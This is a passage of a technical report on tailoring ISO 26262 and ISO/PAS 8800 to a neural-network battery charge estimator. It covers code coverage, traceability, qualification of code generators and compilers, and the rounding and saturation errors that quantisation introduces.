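Testers can establish the network's longest running time with more confidence than that of a routine with many branches. Each estimate takes 320 multiplications (48 in the first layer, 256 in the second and 16 at the output), whatever the sensor readings are, so the running time hardly varies.

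Integration testing of programmed software also checks the data that components pass to each other. Testers can check this data where the network meets the scaling code and the charging logic, but not inside the network, where the first layer passes 16 numbers to the second and no requirement specifies what any of them should be. In *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, O'Brien (2025), who assesses products at the safety certification company exida, lists testing at internal interfaces among the techniques that do not apply directly to typical AI models.

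In embedded testing, the software runs on its target hardware. Part 6 calls for a test environment that resembles the target, and Salay and Czarnecki consider this even more important for learned components, because training can adapt a network to details of the laboratory. If the laboratory used a better current sensor than the production car has, the network was not trained on the noise in the car's sensor, and its estimates can be less accurate on the road even if the code runs correctly on both machines.

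### Structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have executed. Part 6 lists three measures. Full statement coverage means every statement has run, and full branch coverage means every decision has gone each way. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

A generator might write a hidden layer of the battery network like this:

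```c
for (i = 0; i < 16; i++) {
    sum = b[i];
    for (j = 0; j < n; j++) {
        sum += W[i][j] * x[j];
    }
    if (sum < 0.0f) {
        sum = 0.0f;
    }
    h[i] = sum;
}
```

A single input produces 16 sums in this layer. If at least one sum is negative and at least one is not, the code takes both branches of the test for negative sums. Each loop condition is also both true and false during the run, because every loop starts and ends. One such input therefore gives 100 per cent statement and branch coverage. It also gives 100 per cent MC/DC, because no decision here contains more than one condition.

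Now replace the trained weights and biases with random numbers spread evenly around zero. Each sum is then as likely to be negative as positive, and the chance that all 16 fall on the same side is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{16} = \frac{1}{32{,}768}$$

Even if the two hidden layers have separate code, the same input will almost certainly cover every branch. The network still has 100 per cent coverage, although it is useless as a charge estimator. If the generator uses a built-in maximum function instead of the test, the loops are the only branches left in the layer's arithmetic, and any input covers them.

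Coverage is informative for programmed software because different behaviours usually have their own code. Suppose the coulomb-counting routine treats temperatures below −10 °C separately. If nobody tests a cold cell, the coverage report shows a branch that never ran, so the tester knows what is missing. The network uses the same loops for cold and warm cells, so its coverage report would not reveal the missing test. O'Brien describes the purpose of coverage analysis as confirming that no requirements are missing and that the software does nothing unintended. Code coverage cannot reveal unintended behaviour in the network because that behaviour is in the weights.

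Full coverage still shows that the tests executed all of the generated code. This rules out dead code, such as code for a layer type the network does not use, and untested routines that could start running in the car. Coverage is also as useful as usual for the programmed code around the network, such as the lines that clip the estimate to between 0 and 100 per cent.

Salay and Czarnecki kept the coverage requirement and pointed to measures designed for networks. Neuron coverage, for example, is the share of a network's units that the tests activate. With only 32 hidden units, a handful of measurements could achieve it. A stricter measure would look at which units are active together. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network reduces to one linear formula, so each pattern resembles a path through a program. Each unit in the first layer switches on at a plane in the three-dimensional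 space of inputs, and 16 planes divide that space into at most

$$\binom{16}{0}+\binom{16}{1}+\binom{16}{2}+\binom{16}{3} = 697$$

regions. The second layer can divide each region into at most 697 again, which gives an upper limit of 485,809 patterns. Testers could realistically try to cover the ones that occur. They would then know that they had exercised every formula in the network, though any of those formulas could still give a wrong estimate between the tested points.

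### Traceability

For traceability under Part 6, engineers link each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. This lets them find unimplemented requirements and code that no requirement covers.

The 5-point requirement can be traced to the network as a whole. Engineers can link it to a particular weights file, the training data and the test results, but not to an individual weight. In the other direction, the loops in the code can be traced back to the description of the layers, but an individual weight cannot be traced back to anything. O'Brien says that requirements cannot be traced to the implementation in a neural network. This is true inside the network, but engineers can still keep a complete trace up to its boundary.

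Such a trace is useful only if it identifies the exact weights. Salay and colleagues point out that two training runs on the same data can produce networks that behave alike but have completely different internals. Test results for one set of weights are therefore not evidence for another, even if the C loops are identical.

Engineers can also reduce the number of requirements that must be traced to the network. Salay and Czarnecki suggest splitting a component so that ordinary code implements whatever engineers can specify completely. If the battery controller has to detect a disconnected temperature sensor, a programmed check that runs before the network can do it, and a reviewer can trace the requirement to a line of code.

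### What ISO/PAS 8800 did about the gaps

The Waterloo assessments predate both the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. ISO/PAS 8800 has its own analysis of the gaps in Annex C, which is seven pages long in the published document and informative, meaning that it gives guidance without setting requirements. In ISO's August 2024 draft, the annex gave about one page to tailoring Part 4, the system level, and about six to Part 6. This fits the pattern above, in which the difficulties increase from the system down to the unit.

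Annex F, also informative, deals with identifying the software units in systems based on neural networks. The choice of unit matters because Part 6 attaches so much evidence to it. There are several candidates in the battery network:

- A single hidden unit has a weighted sum that is easy to test, but nobody can say what its output ought to mean.
- A layer corresponds to a C function. Testers can compare its arithmetic with a reference calculation, which shows that the function multiplies and adds correctly.
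- The whole network is the smallest piece to which the 5-point requirement applies.

In this example, it makes sense to treat each layer as a unit when collecting evidence about the code, and the whole network as the unit when collecting evidence about the estimate. A supplier who reports only that every unit passed its tests may have tested the layers without ever checking the estimate.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the main text of ISO/PAS 8800 as shifting the focus from the implementation to the data and tooling. It also criticises the specification for assuming that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into performance targets for the AI component, which has not happened for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. This criticism applies less to the battery network, because its 5-point limit follows directly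 from the charging limit.

Part 6 of ISO 26262 names methods such as code coverage and equivalence classes, which group inputs that the software should treat alike. Validas finds ISO/PAS 8800 less concrete and notes that it lacks the AI-specific verification methods and metrics in the German application rule VDE-AR 2842-61. O'Brien sees this openness as an advantage because companies can develop their own techniques, but adds that there is no agreement yet on how to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

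Practice is also at an early stage. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026) reports interviews with industry professionals and researchers about ISO/PAS 8800. Some individuals knew it, but their organisations largely lacked formal procedures for conforming to it. The main round had only twelve interviews, so it shows little about the industry as a whole. Even so, a supplier should not expect its customers to have settled how Part 6 should be tailored.

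### Whether tailoring is enough

Salay and Czarnecki believe that Part 6 can be adapted. In their view, it rests on a single principle, that developing software with enough rigour reduces the risk of failure to an acceptable level, and the ASIL determines how much rigour is enough. The principle is not specific to programming, so engineers can also apply it to data, model choice and training. The twelve requirements that Salay and Czarnecki added are mostly about these.

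The objection is that Part 6 assumes a full specification, which engineers refine and verify step by step down the left side of the V model. Salay and colleagues take this point from earlier work by Spanfelner and others, and accept that training data break the assumption because they are always incomplete. Training does not verify the network either, since it fits the network to the same examples that would have to serve as its specification.

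The objection is strongest for perception, where nobody can fully define a pedestrian. In the battery example, state of charge has an exact definition, so engineers can still write the requirement at the top of the V. But they cannot break that 5-point requirement into smaller requirements for layers and weights, so all of the evidence about accuracy has to come from the network as a whole rather than from small verified parts.

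Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld give a different reason, which is that older standards assume a deterministic relationship between code and behaviour. That reason does not fit the battery network, which always returns the same estimate for the same three readings. Its code and weights entirely determine its behaviour, but people cannot predict that behaviour by reading them.

Tailoring also leaves the link between rigour and risk uncertain. Part 6 does not require engineers to measure how often software fails, and O'Brien describes a consensus among assessors that hardware is judged quantitatively and software qualitatively. ISO/PAS 8800 treats learned components more like hardware, because it relies on statistical tests to show that they meet their performance requirements. The comparison is limited because random hardware faults occur in individual cars at different times, whereas every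 car with the same weights makes the same error on the same readings, so a cold night could expose one weakness in thousands of cars at once.

Tailoring therefore works well for the architecture, the generated code and its integration, where engineers can meet Part 6 much as before, but it cannot supply the refinement missing inside the network. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) similarly finds that ISO/PAS 8800 gives the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning risks, but that the existing standards together still do not fully cover the limitations of deep networks.

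### Plans for the third edition

The third edition of ISO 26262 may bring some of this tailoring into Part 6 itself. UL also forecast in 2024 that the new edition would have to align with ISO/PAS 8800. DIN still lists the new Part 6 as a working draft, and no published text yet shows which requirements will change.

The new rules for networks may be split between Part 6 of ISO 26262 and the planned ISO 8800 series. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* comes from the same subcommittee as ISO 26262, which should help keep the two series consistent, but the subcommittee has not published how it will divide the work between them.

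A project that starts now has to do its own tailoring of the 2018 edition. For each requirement in Part 6, its engineers should record whether the evidence concerns the C code, the network as a whole or both. Where a requirement has no counterpart, they should record what they used instead. For structural coverage, for example, they would state that the tests executed all of the generated code and cite separate evidence for the accuracy of the estimate.

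## Classifying and qualifying a software tool

Engineers test generated C code because code generators have bugs. MathWorks sells Simulink, in which engineers draw control designs as block diagrams, and Embedded Coder, which turns the diagrams into C. MathWorks' *Bug Fixes in R2026b Prerelease* lists at least seven Embedded Coder faults that could make the generated code wrong. One affects models that contain Assignment and Reshape blocks, and another affects models with two connected subsystems that are never active at the same time. An entry for MATLAB Coder, a related generator, describes "incorrect cancellation of negative factor in inequalities". Cancelling a negative factor reverses an inequality, so a mistake could turn "stop charging above 95 per cent" into "stop charging below 95 per cent". One fault in a third generator, Simulink Coder, came from the routines that make its output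 comply with MISRA, a set of rules for writing safer C.

Researchers find such faults by generating random models, processing each in more than one way and comparing the results. The tools described in *Automated Testing of a Commercial Cyber-Physical System Development Tool Chain* found 21 separate bugs in production versions of Simulink, and MathWorks confirmed all of them. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues applied the same idea to embedded code in *Partition Based Differential Testing for Finding Embedded Code Generation Bugs in Simulink*.

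Yang, Chen and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to C compiler developers over three years (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong machine code for some valid programs.

These counts don't measure the chance that a particular project will run into a fault. Random test programs contain stranger code than most battery controllers, and a public bug list is long partly because the vendor looks for bugs and publishes them. Wrong code is worrying because it often compiles and runs without any error message. MathWorks warns that a generator's output might contain bugs that a compiler does not detect. ISO 26262 deals with this risk in clause 11 of Part 8.

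### The procedure in clause 11

Conrad, Sandmann and Munier (2011), in *Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262*, give two conditions for the clause to apply. An activity that the standard requires must rely on the tool working correctly, and nobody fully examines or verifies the relevant output. The engineers then go through these steps:

1. Describe the use. Bagnara (2021), in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*, lists what to record: the tool and its version, its configuration, the task, the environment in which it runs, and the highest ASIL of the software involved.
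2. List the ways in which the tool could fail in that use. TÜV SÜD's *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools*, a set of slides from a large German certification body, suggests starting from the tool's inputs and outputs and using the methods of failure mode and effects analysis.
3. Decide the tool impact. It is TI1 if there is an argument that a malfunction can neither introduce an error into the safety-related software nor let one pass undetected. Otherwise it is TI2. A program that only formats meeting minutes is TI1. Code generators, compilers and test tools are TI2.
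4. Decide the tool error detection. It is TD1 if there is high confidence that somebody or something will prevent or detect the malfunction, TD2 if the confidence is medium, and TD3 in all other cases. Checks inside the tool count, and so do reviews and tests elsewhere in the project.
5. Read the tool confidence level, or TCL, from the table below.
6. If the result is TCL2 or TCL3, qualify the tool.

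| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Engineers consider the ASIL only in the last step, when they choose a qualification method, and not when they use this table. If a tool's uses have different TCLs, the highest one determines what qualification the tool needs.

"High" and "medium" confidence have no numerical thresholds, so two competent engineers can rate the same checks differently. TÜV SÜD describes TD3 as detection by coincidence, so an assessor can ask which planned check would find each possible failure. If no planned check would find it and detection relies on someone happening to notice, the rating is TD3.

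### One generator, two ratings

Coulomb counting is a good conventional example. Suppose engineers have drawn it as a block diagram in which the controller also corrects the estimate from the cell's voltage once no current has flowed for two hours. A counter that goes up ten times a second measures this rest period. The estimate has to meet the same 5-point requirement as the network's estimate, at ASIL C.

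Suppose a fault in the generator makes it store this counter in 16 bits instead of 32. Two hours take 72,000 counts, but a 16-bit counter only reaches 65,535. It returns to zero after 1 hour and 49 minutes, so the correction never happens, and errors in the measured current keep adding up.

In the first project, engineers review the diagram and test it against its requirements. They then test the diagram and the compiled code back to back, with the code on its target processor, and measure the coverage of both. Any test with a long rest exposes the fault, because the diagram corrects its estimate and the code does not. If the testers forgot to include a long rest, the coverage report would show that the correction never ran, and they would add the test. The generator is TI2 because its output goes into the car, but this testing makes TD1 defensible. The generator is therefore TCL1 and needs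 no qualification.

MathWorks reached the same rating for a real generator. According to *Qualifying Software Tools According to ISO 26262*, by Conrad, Munier and Rauch, the company had an earlier version of Embedded Coder assessed in 2009 under a draft of the standard. MathWorks had written a reference workflow, a fixed sequence of reviews and tests for users to perform on the model and the generated code. TÜV SÜD's certification report found that the whole workflow gave a high degree of confidence, which led to a rating of TCL1. For users who followed only a suitable part of it, MathWorks assumed medium confidence and TCL2.

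The second project uses the same generator for the same diagram. To save time, its managers have dropped the back-to-back tests and the code review and rely on tests of the finished vehicle. Few of those tests leave the car standing for two hours and then check the charge estimate to within a few points, so they would catch the counter fault only by luck. The generator is therefore rated TD3, which makes it TCL3. Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Automotive Software with ISO 26262 and ASPICE* (2022), a handbook from the vendor of another generator, gives the same rating to any code generator whose output nobody verifies. Part 6 highly recommends back-to-back testing at ASIL C and D, so the second project also has to justify dropping it.

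The rating therefore applies to a particular use of the tool. Siemens, which sells chip design software, advises its customers that the TCL depends on the process step as well as the tool. TCL1 means the project needs little confidence in the tool, so it is not a mark of quality. Bagnara lists "TCL1 can be reached" among the marketing phrases that an expert witness would discredit in court.

The word "qualified" can mislead in the same way. In their 2010 paper, Conrad and colleagues wrote that a user at TCL1 can claim tool qualification without applying any of the qualification methods. When a supplier says its generator is qualified, an assessor should ask for the TCL and the method. The supplier may have relied entirely on the project's own tests, in which case the assessor needs to see them.

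Those tests need a trustworthy test tool. Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* rates the company's own product, Reactis, which can run back-to-back tests. It rates Reactis as TI2 in every use and generally as TCL3, because most uses have at least one possible error that would be found only by chance. The first project may therefore have to qualify its test tool even if it avoids qualifying its generator.

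Comparing a simulation with the generated code can also miss a fault that both contain, because their outputs would agree. MathWorks lists almost the same inequality fault for Simulink as for MATLAB Coder, which suggests that they share some code.

Conrad and colleagues also pointed out in 2010 that one test can support a TD1 rating for several tools. In the first project, the comparison on the target processor checks both the generator and the compiler, so if that test is weak, it supports neither rating. They found no guidance in the draft standard on this double counting. They also feared that companies would manipulate their classifications to avoid qualification. An assessor can guard against both problems by listing each check beside every tool whose rating depends on it, then looking for evidence that somebody carried it out.

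### The four qualification methods

Clause 11 lists four methods for qualifying a tool at TCL2 or TCL3. The table combines the standard's separate tables for the two levels; "++" means highly recommended and "+" means recommended.

| Method | TCL2, ASIL A, B or C | TCL2, ASIL D | TCL3, ASIL A or B | TCL3, ASIL C or D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | ++ | + | ++ | + |
| Evaluation of the tool's development process | ++ | + | ++ | + |
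| Validation of the tool | + | ++ | + | ++ |
| Development in accordance with a safety standard | + | ++ | + | ++ |

For ASIL C, the standard highly recommends different methods at TCL2 and TCL3. At TCL2, the supplier could rely on the generator's record in earlier projects or on an audit of its vendor. In the second project, at TCL3, the standard highly recommends validating the generator or using one that its vendor developed to a safety standard. The four methods are alternatives, and Ansys reads the table as requiring one of the highly recommended ones.

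The conditions for qualifying a tool through increased confidence from use are hard to meet because tools change often. TÜV SÜD lists them as the same purpose and use cases, a comparable environment, enough data, an unchanged specification and a systematic record of known errors. A supplier that has used a generator for ten years has probably used a dozen or more versions of it, with different options on different projects.

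An assessor evaluates the vendor's development process by comparing it with a suitable standard. TÜV SÜD notes that this requires an audit of the vendor, and another audit for new versions. A good process makes faults less likely, but an audit does not test the blocks and options that a project uses.

Validation means testing whether the tool meets its specification, analysing any errors found, and checking how the tool reacts to abnormal conditions. Validating a compiler takes tens of thousands of tests. Bagnara insists that users validate the tool in their own environment, with the exact configuration they use for production.

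The configuration matters because C leaves many details to the compiler. Bagnara counts 112 such choices in the 1999 version of the language. With only two options for each, there are

$$2^{112} \approx 5 \times 10^{33}$$

possible dialects, and changing one compiler setting can switch from one dialect to another. Optimisation settings change the machine code too. Bagnara gives the example of a C function with one short loop, where a single test covers the whole function. Without optimisation, that test also covers all the machine code. With strong optimisation, the compiler adds several branches to process numbers in groups, and the same test misses some of them. Bagnara puts the typical figure at 50 to 80 per cent MC/DC coverage of the machine code when coverage of the source is complete. A project's own unit tests are therefore a poor substitute for validating the compiler.

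The validation tests can also have gaps. MathWorks' list of fixes includes one for a missing test of a single block in an aviation qualification kit. Such gaps make it worthwhile to verify and validate the test suite, as Validas does in its tool qualification process.

The fourth method is to develop the tool in accordance with a safety standard. No safety standard fully fits software tools, so the vendor selects the relevant requirements from a standard such as ISO 26262, IEC 61508 or the aviation standard DO-178. Ansys used this method for its code generator, SCADE Suite KCG.

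Whichever method they choose, the engineers write up the classification in one report and the qualification in another, including any malfunctions they found and any limits on use. An independent party then reviews the result.

### What a tool certificate covers

Most suppliers buy a commercial generator that comes with a certificate, usually from TÜV SÜD or a similar body, and a kit of reports, templates and tests, rather than qualifying one from scratch. Conrad and colleagues call this prequalification in their 2011 paper. The vendor classifies and qualifies the tool for an assumed typical use, and the user checks that the real project matches it.

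In its slides, TÜV SÜD sets three conditions on a tool's certificate. The certificate is valid only for the certified versions. Users must follow the manual and be able to show that they did. Any use the manual does not list needs its own TI, TD and TCL.

MathWorks' *Products Supported by IEC Certification Kit* gives a practical example of the first condition. The kit supports Embedded Coder for ISO 26262 from R2012a to R2026a, so a project moving to a newer release has to check whether the kit covers it yet. MathWorks' *Qualification of Embedded Coder and AUTOSAR Blockset* defines the scope as turning an executable model into production C or C++ code for application software. This does not include compiling the code.

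Options and blocks also matter. One of the seven Embedded Coder faults occurs only on a particular processor with parameters set to "Inlined", and another only when users customise how the generated function passes its arguments. Engineers should compare their blocks and settings with the manual and the vendor's current fault list. They should repeat the check before release, since users may have reported new faults after TÜV SÜD issued the certificate.

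Two generators can both have TÜV SÜD certificates for work up to ASIL D and still leave very different duties to the user:

| | Embedded Coder | SCADE Suite KCG 6.6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main support for trusting the code | The user's tests, following the reference workflow | The way the vendor developed the generator |
| Qualification methods | Evaluation of the development process, and validation | Development in accordance with safety standards |
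| Highest TCL covered | TCL2 in the 2010 account | TCL3 |
| Testing of the generated code against the model | Part of the reference workflow | Not needed, according to Ansys |

MathWorks notes that it does not develop its products with a process certified to IEC 61508, but the workflow makes up for this. A supplier that buys Embedded Coder, skips the tests in the workflow and cites the certificate has therefore removed the main reason to trust the code. In their 2011 paper, Conrad and colleagues allow users to depart from the typical use only if the TCL for their actual use is no higher than the one the vendor assumed. Under the 2010 terms, the second project, at TCL3, could not rely on a qualification for TCL2.

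KCG's users must also meet conditions set out in its safety case, some of which the handbook reproduces. Users must check that they installed the tool correctly, protect the computer it runs on, and read the log file for errors and warnings. To catch a hardware fault in that computer, they can run KCG twice and compare the results. They must not test two floating-point numbers for exact equality in a model. By far their largest task is developing the model itself to the integrity level that the safety standard requires.

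Users have to check the compiler separately. Ansys supplies sample programs for this, made from the kinds of C that KCG generates. It tells users to expect evidence of full compiler validation from the compiler's supplier or another source.

Bagnara calls talk of certified tools a "marketing hoax" because users can only qualify a tool for their own use and remain responsible for it. Neither Bagnara nor TÜV SÜD is neutral, because Bagnara is chief technology officer of BUGSENG, which sells a code analyser, and TÜV SÜD earns money from certificates. Their views are closer than Bagnara's language suggests. TÜV SÜD also leaves unlisted uses to the user, and Bagnara thinks a good qualification kit can cut the work by a factor of 10 to 100. Part 8 supports their shared view, with separate requirements on the validity of a predetermined TCL or qualification and on whether the tool complies with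 its evaluation criteria or its qualification. An assessor should read the full report behind a certificate before accepting the certificate as evidence.

### From a correct model to correct code

A qualified generator is useful because it lets engineers apply what they know about a model to the code. The argument has two premises. Let *x* be a situation, meaning the true state of the cell and the sensor readings that result from it. Let *M(x)* be the model's output in that situation and *C(x)* the code's output, and let *P* be the safety property. Then:

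$$\text{Premise 1:}\quad P(x, M(x)) \text{ for every } x$$

$$\text{Premise 2:}\quad C(x) = M(x) \text{ for every } x$$

$$\text{Conclusion:}\quad P(x, C(x)) \text{ for every } x$$

In words, if the model satisfies the property and translation preserves the model's meaning, the code satisfies the property. The logic is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise. (For a model with memory, such as the coulomb counter, *x* has to include the whole history of readings since the controller started.)

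The model and the code often can't be expected to give exactly equal outputs, because they may round numbers differently. Suppose the code's estimate can differ from the model's by up to 0.1 percentage points. The model's error then has to stay within 4.9 points for the code's error to stay within 5. Engineers who rely on this argument should state the difference they allow and subtract it from the error limit when they test the model.

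Premise 2 covers every translation step. A certificate for the code generator supports the step from the diagram to C, but the step from C to machine code requires separate evidence about the compiler. Back-to-back tests on the target processor support both steps, but only for the inputs tested.

Premise 1 needs separate evidence. Suppose an engineer enters a capacity of 110 ampere-hours in the diagram for a cell that holds 100. When the cell goes from empty to full in one charge, the estimate reaches only 100/110, or about 91 per cent. That is 9 points too low, which breaks the safety requirement, and even a perfect generator would reproduce the error. Ansys promises faithful code for any "correct" set of models, but the diagram with the wrong capacity is correct in that sense because it follows all the rules of the modelling language.

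Engineers support premise 1 for a conventional diagram by reviewing it against its requirements and testing it. A reviewer who knows the cell can spot the 110 quickly. The argument for a trained network has the same form, but premise 1 becomes a claim about the learned function.

### Aviation and formally verified compilers

Aviation has stricter rules for premise 2. Under DO-178B, the older standard for airborne software, a tool needs qualification if it can introduce an error or fail to detect one, nobody will verify its output, and the applicant uses that output to meet or replace one of the standard's objectives. A code generator that needs qualification must satisfy the same development objectives as the software it produces, unless the applicant can justify a lower level to the authorities. ISO 26262, by contrast, lets a supplier choose among four qualification methods even at ASIL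 D, and its clause does not distinguish generators from test tools.

The aviation rules give formal credit for using a qualified tool, which lets the applicant leave out specified verification work. Conrad and colleagues found no such credits in the 2009 draft of ISO 26262, and argued that this gave companies little reason to qualify a tool if they could avoid it.

DO-330, a separate document that accompanies the newer DO-178C, sets out the aviation rules for tools. It has five tool qualification levels, and TQL-1 is the most demanding. According to AdaCore's *TQL 1 Qualification of a Model Based Code Generator* (2016), TQL-1 ensures that the tool's operational requirements define every rule for translating the model into source code. These rules give premise 2 a definite meaning, because nobody can judge whether a generator translated a block correctly without a rule for what the block should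 become. Carmakers can benefit too, because Ansys developed KCG to TQL-1 and uses that as part of its evidence for ISO 26262.

Mathematical proof can go further. Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed the C compiler CompCert together with a computer-checked proof. The theorem applies to any source program whose behaviour the C language defines. If CompCert compiles such a program successfully, the resulting assembly code does only what the source program allows. This establishes premise 2 for one translation step, for all such programs and all their inputs. The theorem does not apply to a program that reads past the end of an array, for example, because C does not define what happens then. It also covers translation only as far as assembly code, so the assembler and linker need other evidence.

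Yang and colleagues put CompCert through the same random tests as the other compilers and found errors in parts that the proof did not cover at the time. In about six years of processor time, they found no wrong code from the early 2011 development version, the only compiler they tested for which this was true.

Proving a whole compiler correct takes years, so other researchers check each translation separately. *Translation Validation* describes this approach for industrial generators that translate SIGNAL, a language for control software, into C. After each run, an automatic check verifies that the C program correctly implements its source program. Much as in the first battery project, the generator can have faults as long as the check catches them, but this check covers all inputs instead of a sample. Engineers would still have to trust the checking program, and checking gets harder as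 the generator optimises more heavily.

Clause 11 has no separate method for either kind of proof. A supplier that uses CompCert for the battery controller would have to present the theorem as part of one of the four methods, probably validation or development to a safety standard. A supplier that checks each translation could instead use the check to argue for TD1.

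## Turning a trained network into code with a qualified generator

The coulomb-counting diagram became machine code in two translations, one by the code generator and one by the compiler. The battery network goes through several more, some before the code generator starts. Premise 2, that the code gives the same outputs as the model, has to hold across all of these translations.

### The steps from the training framework to the processor

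The last column of this table assumes a commercial generator with a certificate for turning models into C.

| Step | What can change | Responsible tool | Does the generator's qualification reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export to ONNX | Meaning of an operation, order of rows and columns | Exporter in the training framework | No |
| Graph optimisation | Order of floating-point sums | Exporter, separate optimiser or generator | Only if the generator does it and the manual lists it |
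| Quantisation | Rounding, saturation | Separate quantiser or generator | Only if the generator does it and the manual lists it |
| Generation of C | Meaning of an operation, memory layout | Code generator | Yes, for certified versions and listed uses |
| Calls to a kernel library | All the arithmetic inside the call | Library | No, only the call itself |
| Compilation | Rounding, order of sums, timing | Compiler | No, the compiler needs its own evidence |
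| Execution | Timing, behaviour of special arithmetic units | Processor | No, this takes hardware evidence and tests on the target |

Export is error-prone because it changes how the network is described. In PyTorch, a network is a Python program with parameters attached. The exporter turns it into a graph, which is a fixed list of standard operations and the data that flow between them. A tool could confuse the rows and columns of a weight matrix, for example. The battery network's first matrix is 16 by 3, so the tool would probably stop with an error. The second is 16 by 16, so nobody would notice the mistake until they compared outputs.

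Real tools have had similar faults. MathWorks lists one in which the prediction function in Deep Learning Toolbox, its neural network product, could return arrays with their dimensions in the wrong order. It lists another in MATLAB Coder involving softmax, an operation that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. The generated code could give different results from MATLAB if the program had rearranged the array before applying softmax.

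Graph optimisation rewrites the graph to make it run faster. For example, a tool might merge the scaling of the sensor readings into the first layer's weights, which saves a step and is mathematically identical. The computed results still differ slightly, because a processor rounds after each operation and the rounding depends on the order of operations. In single precision, adding 0.5 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0, while subtracting before adding 0.5 gives 0.5.

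The battery network's numbers are much closer together in size. Suppose the terms in its last layer, ignoring their signs, add up to 1,000. Each term goes through at most 17 roundings, so the error in the estimate from that layer is at most about

$$17 \times (6 \times 10^{-8}) \times 1000 \approx 0.001 \text{ percentage points}$$

Two different orders can therefore differ by about 0.002 points, which is negligible beside the 5 points allowed.

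Compression changes the network far more. MathWorks' *Embedded AI with MATLAB and Simulink* recommends pruning (removing parameters), then projection (replacing layers with smaller ones), then quantisation, with fine-tuning after each step. Fine-tuning is further training, so it produces a new learned function, and tests of the original network against measured cells no longer apply. An assessor should treat pruning and projection as part of training even when the same product generates the code.

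Next, the supplier chooses between generated code and an interpreter, a program in the car that reads the model file and carries out its operations. dSPACE, a German maker of development tools for vehicle electronics, recommends generating C or C++ because an interpreter uses more memory and computing power and makes timing harder to predict. The choice also affects the safety argument, because an interpreter is itself safety-related software in the vehicle, and using one leaves no generated C for the code generator's qualification to cover.

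A generator can write out the network's arithmetic directly or call a kernel library, a set of ready-made routines for common network operations. MathWorks offers both. Setting the library option to "none" produces standalone code for any processor. Other settings use CMSIS-NN, a library for Arm microcontrollers, or the chip vendor's own software for a neural accelerator. In MathWorks' *Workflow for Deep Learning C/C++ Code Generation for Simulink Models*, the generated code calls libraries from Intel or Arm. Library routines run in the car, so they need evidence as vehicle software, for example under the clause in Part 8 on qualifying software components. An assessor therefore has to consider the library setting as carefully as the choice of generator.

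Generated code can fail even when its arithmetic is correct, if it overwrites a value it still needs. *The Benefits of TinyAI for CAM Control Systems* (Dickie, 2025), from the automotive software company ETAS, describes a generator whose code overwrites inputs with outputs once the inputs are no longer needed, saving up to half the working memory. This suits convolutions, where each output depends on a few neighbouring inputs. In the battery network, every unit in the second layer needs all 16 values from the first. If the code overwrote one of those values after computing a single unit, it would corrupt the other 15 units.

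The compiler can then combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. Certified compilers are available, but their certificates cover different things. Electronic Specifier's *HighTec's latest C/C++ compiler achieves ISO 26262* reports certification up to ASIL D for the compiler itself. For its qualification kit, *Qkit*, HighTec says that TÜV certified the qualification method, which users then apply to the compiler in their own project.

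### Rounding and saturation in quantisation

Quantisation deliberately changes the numbers, so its effect needs its own calculation. A single unit with two inputs is enough to show the arithmetic. Let *y* be the estimated charge as a fraction of a full cell:

$$y = 0.503a - 0.248b$$

At *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.4, this gives 0.3535, or 35.35 per cent. If engineers store the weights in steps of 0.01, the weights become 0.50 and 0.25, and the estimate falls by 0.35 percentage points to 35 per cent.

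Rounding to steps of 0.01 moves a weight by at most 0.005. For any two weights and inputs between 0 and 1, the worst case is therefore 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01, which is 1 point of the 5 allowed. For these particular weights, engineers can calculate the error exactly:

$$\hat{y} - y = -0.003a - 0.002b$$

Rounding these two weights changes the estimate by at most half a point, but any change makes it too low, which is the dangerous direction.

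The general limit grows with the number of inputs. For a step size Δ:

$$|\hat{y} - y| \le \frac{\Delta}{2}\sum_i |x_i|$$

The output unit of the battery network has 16 inputs. If they all lie between 0 and 1 and the step is still 0.01, the limit on the rounding error is 8 points, which is more than the allowance. Rounding errors usually partly cancel, and a typical error with all 16 inputs at 1 would be about 1 point. Engineers therefore can't use the limit alone to show that the quantised network is accurate enough, and have to evaluate the actual rounded weights.

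Quantisers commonly store both the weights and the results of each layer as 8-bit integers, which have 256 possible values. Storing the results this way requires knowing how large they get. In the workflow MathWorks describes, the quantiser determines this from a sample called calibration data, which is unrelated to calibration data in ISO 26262.

Values outside that range saturate, meaning that they stop at the largest number the format can hold. Suppose one hidden unit never exceeded 2.54 in the sample, so the quantiser chose steps of 0.02 and a maximum of 127 steps. On a morning colder than any in the sample, the unit should reach 3.10 but stays at 2.54. If its outgoing weight is 10 percentage points per unit, the estimate is

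$$(3.10 - 2.54) \times 10 = 5.6 \text{ points}$$

too low. This one saturated value breaks the safety requirement, even if the original network was perfectly accurate at that temperature.

Generators can also produce faster code for saturation, which limits a value to a set range. Dickie compares a library routine that accepts any minimum and maximum with generated code that uses a single processor instruction. The instruction always limits to the full 8-bit range, so it can correctly replace the routine only when the chosen limits match that range. If a generator used it for a layer with tighter limits, the code would let through values that the model cuts off.

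According to MathWorks, quantisation can reduce a model's size by 75 per cent. In single precision, the battery network's 353 parameters take up 1,412 bytes. Using 8-bit weights and the usual 32-bit biases reduces that to 452 bytes, saving less than a kilobyte. If the processor has floating-point hardware, a supplier could reasonably skip quantisation for a network this small and avoid having to justify the errors it would introduce.

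### Neural code generators and their certificates

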